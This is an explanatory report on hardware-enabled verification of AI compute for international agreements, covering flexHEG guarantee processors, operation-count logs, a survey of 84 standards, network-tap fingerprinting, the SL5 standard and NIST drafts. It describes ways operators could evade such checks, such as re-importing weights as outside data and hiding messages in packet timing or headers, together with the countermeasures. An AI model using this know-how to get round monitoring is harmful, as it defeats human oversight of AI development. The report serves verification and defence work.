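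Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators would be roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes accelerators typically exchange. The log's size would matter more for short, frequent messages, but they suggest some devices could summarise the counts of a whole group.

A dishonest developer could still evade the limit by training a model up to it, exporting the weights, and bringing them back as "outside data" with a count of zero. One remedy is to have an auditor inspect outside data and sign its hash. Another is to accept large amounts of data only after a delay. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and the delay three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

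The method misses work whose results never leave an accelerator, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. It also assumes that the guarantee processor can correctly count the operations on its own accelerator. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari rates them as the weakest option against a hostile operator because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

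### The engineering still needed and the money so far

Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining work into four projects:

| Project | Main tasks | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Adapt seals, locks, cameras and other existing methods to accelerators | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor | Study existing network cards, then design an open-source processor | 12 to 44 |
| Record of the computation | Create a language for declaring work, ways to check the declarations, and translation tools | About 24 |
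| Automatic checks | Write programs that decide whether the declared work follows the rules | 14 or more |

The estimates total 52 to 92 person-years, or more if the automatic checks turn out to be difficult. Combining the four results into one system would take additional work. The roadmap assumes a budget of $10 million to $100 million and deployment within two to four years if the parts fit easily into modern hardware. If chip makers had to build the functions into new accelerators instead, those chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in leading AI development.

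In this plan, Petrie and Aarne list two kinds of standards as follow-up work after the four projects: standard interfaces, and standards for judging whether other people's versions are trustworthy.

Funding has been less than the roadmap requires. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, some of which might not go ahead. The largest, $1.23 million, was for the engineering company Amodo Design. Another $564,000, about a seventh of the total, was for a "Standards Infrastructure Project" at a company called Earendil. The project's output is unconfirmed.

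More funders have since become interested. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invited proposals for a prototype that checks a chip's location by timing its replies. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, lists new research grants and a programme to help people found organisations in the field. Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing and the research organisation RAND were hiring people to develop prototype verification systems.

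Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. The 2027 target looks unachievable, since organisations were still recruiting people to build prototypes in May 2026.

### Aarne's argument for precise standards

In the 2025 talk on verifiable data centres, Aarne gave standards a much more central role. The plan combined attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. He argued that much of the technology exists in some form but nobody has standardised it, and that governments need precise standards before they can mandate such checks or agree on them.

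The argument is overstated for domestic law. The Chip Security Act would order location checks without a standard and leave details such as the required accuracy to the Commerce Department. The argument is more convincing for international agreements, because two rival governments have no shared department that could set the details later.

Aarne also expected commercial benefits. Customers might trust a verifiable data centre more, developers could show regulators at any time that they were following security rules, and companies could deploy their models abroad more safely. If he is right, companies have their own reasons to help write such standards.

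### A survey of 84 standards

Aarne then mentored a project to find out which standards already existed. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, compiled a list of 84 from 19 organisations and sorted them by the hardware they apply to:

| Hardware | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral between types of chip | 47 | 56% |
| Mainly processors | 19 | 23% |
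| Applicable to GPUs | 12 | 14% |
| Specific to AI | 6 | 7% |

The list covers attestation well. Its main gaps are in what an inspector would do afterwards. Ruiloba Portilla found no standard for keeping tamper-evident logs of a server's activity, sampling those logs and re-running the work, or releasing summary statistics without revealing the confidential records behind them.

Sampling matters because re-running everything would require as much computing as the original work. If an operator logs a million answers from a model and falsifies 1% of them, an inspector who re-runs 300 answers chosen at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. The inspector would need about the same number of samples for a billion answers.

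A standard would have to specify how many samples to take, who chooses them, and what counts as a match. Defining a match is hard because computers round numbers. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders, so an honest operator's answer may differ from the inspector's. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes such problems. Work like this could now be the basis for a standard, which someone would still have to write.

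### How far to trust the survey

Ruiloba Portilla asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to find relevant standards, then used AI to sort and describe them and rate their relevance. A person double-checked the sorting and ratings. AI tools also analyzed gaps by answering questions such as whether any standard could help with a particular task. This was a quick way to map a large field, but "none found" is weaker evidence than it would be if an expert had read all the documents.

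Ruiloba Portilla's clearest mistake is the claim that no standard specifically governs the secure channel between a processor's trusted execution environment and GPU memory. The appendix lists TDISP, PCI-SIG's protocol for connecting a device to a protected virtual machine, and the related standard for encrypting the connection. Ruiloba Portilla rates both as applicable to GPUs and highly relevant. Together, they cover most of the path between the processor and GPU memory.

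TDISP does not specify how a GPU protects data in its own memory, and the encrypted links between NVIDIA's GPUs follow NVIDIA's own design. These gaps matter for a large training cluster, but they are much smaller than the one the survey claims.

The 14% figure can also mislead, because more than half of the standards on the list are neutral between types of chip. These include SPDM, which NVIDIA's GPUs use to report their measurements, and the IETF's attestation token. If the neutral standards count, 59 of the 84, or 70%, could apply to GPUs.

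The total of 84 is also less reliable than it appears. Of the 16 IETF entries, 12 were still drafts. The Trusted Platform Module appears twice, once as the industry's specification and once as the ISO/IEC standard. The list omits IEEE 2952, the 2023 standard for secure computing based on trusted execution environments.

Many of the explanatory notes in the appendix are in the wrong rows. For example, the IETF's draft format for attestation results is correctly rated "high", but the note beside it belongs to another document and describes user interface security of limited relevance. The appendix is still useful for finding standards, but its notes are unreliable.

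The claim that standards for logs and sampling are missing is more believable, because few companies have needed to do the task they would cover. Even so, the survey lists an IETF design for a tamper-evident log of statements about supply chains, which a group could adapt to AI workloads. At least one of the 2026 company drafts, on receipts for a model's answers, describes records that could go into such a log.

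### Who would build a processor that rivals both trust

flexHEG needs a guarantee processor that neither side suspects of hiding a back door. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that an international body would eventually have to standardise the design. It might start with a quick interim standard based on existing technology and then choose among three approaches.

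One option is to review an existing design, preferably an open-source one such as Caliptra. This would be fast, but the NSA's random number generator showed how difficult it can be to prove that a finished design has no hidden weakness. Another is to design everything together from the start and require each side to justify every choice. A third is redundancy, in which each bloc builds its own guarantee processor and the accelerator works only if the two outputs agree. A back door in one processor would then be useless without the other bloc's cooperation.

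Aarne and Petrie suggest that redundancy might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Redundancy doesn't entirely remove the need for trust, because the part that compares the two outputs also needs protection. They propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

### Adding equipment around the chips

A rival approach leaves the accelerators as they are and watches the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, want to make it infeasible for an operator to run secret work and send out the results unnoticed. In simplified form, their system would work like this:

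1. A network tap on each cable receives a copy of the traffic and calculates hashes of it. The inspector keeps the hashes, which do not reveal the data.

2. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and demands the original data.

3. The operator sends those data to a secure facility designed to keep them confidential. If they do not produce the same hashes, the operator has changed or withheld something.

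4. The facility checks whether the data fit the rules, for example by comparing them with the work that the operator declared.

Passive optical splitters make the copies by dividing a beam of light. A splitter has no processor or software that could hide a back door, so both sides can inspect it. Each side can then process its own copy of the light with equipment it trusts.

For steps that need random numbers neither side can control, Cankaya and colleagues use coin-flip protocols. In a common version, each side picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and add them, keeping only the last digit in this simplified example. If the operator picked 7 and the inspector 5, the sum is 12 and the result is 2. Neither can steer the result, because each commits to a number before seeing the other's. Real protocols use very long numbers, since anyone could guess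 a single digit from its hash.

An operator might also hide messages where a later check of the data would miss them, such as in tiny delays between packets, small changes in the light signal, or details of the packet headers. A separate gateway device would erase them before the traffic left the cluster.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is far less than the flexHEG roadmap, but the roadmap is for a working product. The method Cankaya and colleagues propose covers only the cables with taps, so somebody also has to make sure that there are no other cables, that no signals leave by radio, and that nobody carries out a disk. The secure facility also has to be built, and both sides have to accept it.

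*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, compares the approaches. According to the paper, security features inside the chip offer the clearest view of what the chip does, but they pose severe problems if a government does not trust the supplier, and insecure chips might need replacing. Added devices could work with chips that companies have already installed. The paper concludes that operators could probably still get around both the built-in features and the added devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

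The two approaches overlap more than their supporters' arguments suggest. The same paper classes flexHEG as an added device, because engineers could fit it to existing accelerators through the network card. The main disagreement is whether rivals can ever trust the same processor. If they can't, a standard for a shared guarantee processor would be little use, and standards for hashing traffic, requesting samples and re-running work would matter more. These last three are close to the gaps that Ruiloba Portilla identified.

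### Ranking the proposals by feasibility

Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they were to use as of April 2026. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
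| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Timed location checks, chip registries, attestation based on commercial products |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without working prototypes | On-chip counting of operations, flexHEG, proof of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

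Most of the mechanisms that would best help check a treaty are in the lower half of the table. Ansari alone assigned the ratings, based on published work rather than tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. New products can therefore quickly make the ratings outdated, as NVIDIA's protection for groups of GPUs has begun to do.

Ansari also argues against making "tamper-proof" hardware the goal, and distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A company trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack the software, and existing features such as secure boot can address that. A well-funded group outside government could disturb a chip's power supply or measure its emissions to learn a key. A state could open a chip in a laboratory and edit its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips one by one. The more serious danger from a state is a back door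 added during design or manufacture, because it would reach every chip in a production run.

Protection against companies and private groups therefore only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, the realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach to nuclear material. Tamper evidence is a better basis for a standard than "tamper-proof", because a laboratory can test whether a particular attack leaves a mark but cannot test for every possible attack.

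Tamper evidence helps only if inspectors can examine the hardware in person, and it does not stop a government that no longer cares about being caught. Petrie and Aarne add that some seals used in nuclear verification have reportedly been defeated.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a second taxonomy published in July, also assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. This keeps the engineering question clear, but a standards committee would have to deal with those problems.

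### What safety groups have sent to standards bodies

There is no known submission of flexHEG or the network tap design to the IETF, NIST, ISO/IEC, the IEEE, the Open Compute Project or the CHIPS Alliance. The main works appeared elsewhere:

| Work | Date | Where it appeared | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG reports | April 2025 | Reports for ARIA | No known submission to a standards body |
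| Survey of 84 standards | Autumn 2025 | Research mentoring programme | No known submission |
| SL5 standard, version 0.1 | March 2026, updated in June | The task force's own publication | Open to feedback; no known adoption by NIST |
| Network tap design | June 2026 | Research paper | No known submission |

The proposal closest in form to an official standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI data centres to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. According to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group began in March 2025 and has a technical track of about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre providers.

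The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 security requirements on matters that need years of planning, such as buildings, hardware and staff. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which means it adapts the catalogue to one use, much as a profile narrows a standard. Federal agencies and their suppliers already know the catalogue, so the document is easier for them to use. But anyone can write an overlay, and NIST has not approved this one.

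NIST is working on the same subject. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) is part of a NIST series of SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems. In NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with older supercomputers and look for gaps in their security. NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, connects the draft to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

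The comment period gave the SL5 Task Force and similar groups an obvious chance to submit comments, but it is unconfirmed whether any of them did. The overlay approach also had support outside the task force. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommended starting from NIST's existing controls until a standard specific to AI data centres was available.

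Safety researchers also met at the May 2026 workshop, held alongside an IEEE security conference, but they submitted nothing to IEEE. The conference is an academic event with no role in approving IEEE standards. Aarne and Petrie name Caliptra as a possible basis for flexHEG, but no one is known to have contributed to Caliptra's code for this purpose.

As far as anyone has documented, none of these bodies rejected the proposals, because nobody submitted them. Researchers may still have spoken at meetings or advised a company's representatives without leaving a public record.

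### Why the proposals have stayed outside

Immature technology explains part of the absence. Nobody can write an exact specification for a guarantee processor that hasn't been designed, so it makes sense to settle the design first. But people can still post Internet-Drafts, as Messous and Hillier both did without describing any implementation. A format for logging AI work would not have to wait for new chips, because the mathematics of tamper-evident logs is well understood.

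Researchers may also have expected a new international body to set the standard. Aarne and Petrie describe a body that governments would create when they wanted an agreement. It would set the standard and oversee chip production. On this view, there is little reason to approach the IETF or ISO/IEC now. But the new body would have to start without agreed formats when governments were in a hurry.

The lack of a commercial buyer is a stronger explanation. The specifications that quickly became widespread solved a problem for companies that buy or sell hardware. A guarantee processor would add cost and would mainly benefit governments and the public. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of only 1% or 2% in typical circumstances, and about 5% if regulations required it.

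A related issue is which adversary to design against, since treaty verification has to assume that a machine's owner might cheat. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial designs usually assume weaker attackers, and the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* points out that accelerator makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. Companies that own data centres also sit on the committees that would approve a standard, so they would vote on equipment that monitors them.

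The SL5 standard supports this explanation. It is expensive and hard to meet, yet engineers from leading AI companies helped with it because it protects those companies' models from thieves. The standard could also hinder inspectors. Ruiloba Portilla lists encrypted data as an obstacle for network taps, and a tap can read less of a data centre's traffic if the centre encrypts more of it to keep out spies.

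The IETF's policies on surveillance may be another obstacle, though no known source applies them to AI hardware. In RFC 2804, published in 2000, the IETF decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. RFC 7258, from 2014, treats pervasive monitoring, the widespread collection of people's communications or of data about them, as an attack that protocols should resist where possible.

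A declared network tap would probably not count as wiretapping under RFC 2804, whose definition requires that neither the sender nor the recipient knows about the third party. A cluster's operator would know about the tap, but it would also copy the traffic of the operator's customers, who might not know. An agreement could require operators to tell them.

RFC 7258 could cause more trouble. It makes no exception for good motives, on the grounds that a protocol cannot distinguish a benevolent observer from a malicious one. A participant could object that hashing all traffic and handing over samples on request is large-scale monitoring. Supporters could reply that the inspector sees only hashes, and that the samples go to a facility designed to keep them confidential. The objection would be much weaker against flexHEG's signed counts or against attestation in general, because a device that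 reports on itself does not intercept anyone's messages.

Even if the objection were correct, it would apply only to the IETF and would not explain why nobody has taken the designs to the IEEE or the Open Compute Project. RFC 2804 also favours describing such methods openly, so the designs could still be published as an informational document.

If the main obstacle is the lack of a buyer, the parts of these proposals that companies want should move first. Proof of which model produced an answer shows early signs of this. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes such proof as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because a developer can use it to detect insiders who tamper with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights. An auditor could use the same signatures to check that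 the model in service is the one that passed its safety tests.
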